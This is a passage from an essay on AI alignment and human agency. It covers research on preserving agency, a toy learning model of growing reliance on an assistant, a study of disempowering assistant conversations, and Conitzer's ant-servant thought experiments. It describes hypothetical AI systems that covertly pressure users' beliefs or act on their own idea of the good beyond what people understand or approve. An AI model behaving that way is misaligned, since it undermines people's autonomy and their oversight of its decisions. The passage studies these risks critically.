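A designer might try to protect her with a purely physical rule, such as forbidding the machine from affecting her brain except through her senses. That rule excludes surgery and drugs but permits the sign outside the shop and any sentence that works like the sign. A stricter rule could require the machine to leave her future behaviour as it would have been without the machine. This needs no concept of agency, but it forbids the machine from telling her anything useful.

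### Preserving agency as a separate goal

A fixed reward function also has a drawback, because people change what they want by growing up, falling in love or reading a book. Suppose a book gets Ana into running, and she comes to love it and gives up her old evenings with friends. Her new life may involve a lot of regret when measured by her old wishes, in which case the definition would count the book as an override, as it does the drug.

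*Position* (2024) proposes making people's long-term agency a goal in its own right. It argues that even a truthful AI that does exactly what people intend is insufficient, because AI systems can reshape what people intend. Its formal definition of an interaction that preserves agency depends on how the interaction affects the person's later ability to form and pursue intentions, so her being content with it now isn't enough.

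The researchers behind this proposal also simulated agency loss in simple environments whose inhabitants learn by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts expectations by the kind of prediction error that dopamine cells seem to signal. A small example, which isn't theirs, shows how the loss can happen while the machine does everything a person asks. Each evening, Ana either plans her own time or lets an assistant plan it. At first she values both at 0.5 and chooses each half the time. Whenever she uses the assistant the evening goes perfectly, which is worth 1, and she adjusts her estimate $V$ by a tenth of the difference:

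$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(1 - V).$$

After twenty such evenings, $V$ is about 0.94. If the odds of her choosing the assistant are $e^{5(V - 0.5)}$, she now chooses it 90% of the time. The assistant has never deceived her or gone against her intentions. But she gets little practice at planning, and if she becomes bad at it, she will rely on the assistant more.

Whether this is a loss is debatable. People are mostly glad to let calculators do their arithmetic. The assistant has freed Ana for things she cares about if planning evenings is a chore to her, but it has taken something away if running her own life matters to her. A measure of agency that doesn't account for her wishes will give the same result in both cases. The researchers think AI systems will increasingly have to judge the long-term effects themselves, since people have no natural defences against losing agency in this way. To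 do this, a system needs a concept of agency, and people would have to trust it to recognise when their own judgement had become unreliable.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines disempowerment partly by a person's values. It studies real conversations with AI assistants, though privacy restrictions limit it to single transcripts. A conversation can disempower someone, on this definition, without damaging any of her abilities. For instance, an assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection. Disempowerment depends mainly on whether the outcome fits her own values, so a change in her behaviour doesn't count by itself. The paper adds that people have to discover those values for themselves. This account helps with the book about running, but it makes the machine's task harder, because the machine must compare the outcome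 with values that Ana may still be working out.

### Humans who serve ants

So far the machine has had to choose between things that Ana can understand. Conitzer asks what happens when it can't explain the options. In seven short memoirs, he imagines humans who serve ants. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, and he assumes that the ants have some way to make this happen.

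In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear the anteaters. They never study disease, and when the ants begin to die they have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

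Later memoirs describe safer arrangements. The humans learn that a fungus is killing the ants. In one story, they are only allowed to pass on information, and ants can't understand infectious disease. In another, they are only allowed to act in ways that ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but can't make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

These two stories support putting welfare above agency. The antifungal would be good for the ants, and a human can see that without a theory of what ants want. A machine that did only what people could understand and approve might withhold a similar cure from us.

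In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred. The humans may do anything except alter it, so they fill Mars and other planets with laboratories devoted to its protection. The ants are safe and never find out that other planets exist. Perhaps they would have liked to live on some of them, even in slightly different hills, but the humans can't take that into account under this arrangement.

In the seventh, the humans try to recover the ants' wishes properly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could grasp it would have to be a very different creature. He adds that the Council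 might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants.

The Council's difficulty suggests that even a perfect account of human wishes wouldn't tell a superintelligence what to do in every situation. It is weaker evidence that those wishes don't matter. Ana has no preferences about options she can't conceive of, but she does have preferences about shops, streets and cigarettes, and a machine can consult them. She may also have views about how others should decide for her when she can't follow the reasons, and ants presumably have no such views. Conitzer considers whether people could, with effort and help, understand a superintelligence well enough to keep contributing to its decisions. He isn't confident that they could, and points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after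 a century.

Conitzer thinks much depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If it is true, a superintelligence might find those facts more reliably than people can, and we might feel more comfortable leaving the decisions to it. In a footnote, he asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. A machine built only to do what is right would go ahead, while one built to respect people would have to ask them first and would need some way to distinguish their answer from one it had put into their heads.
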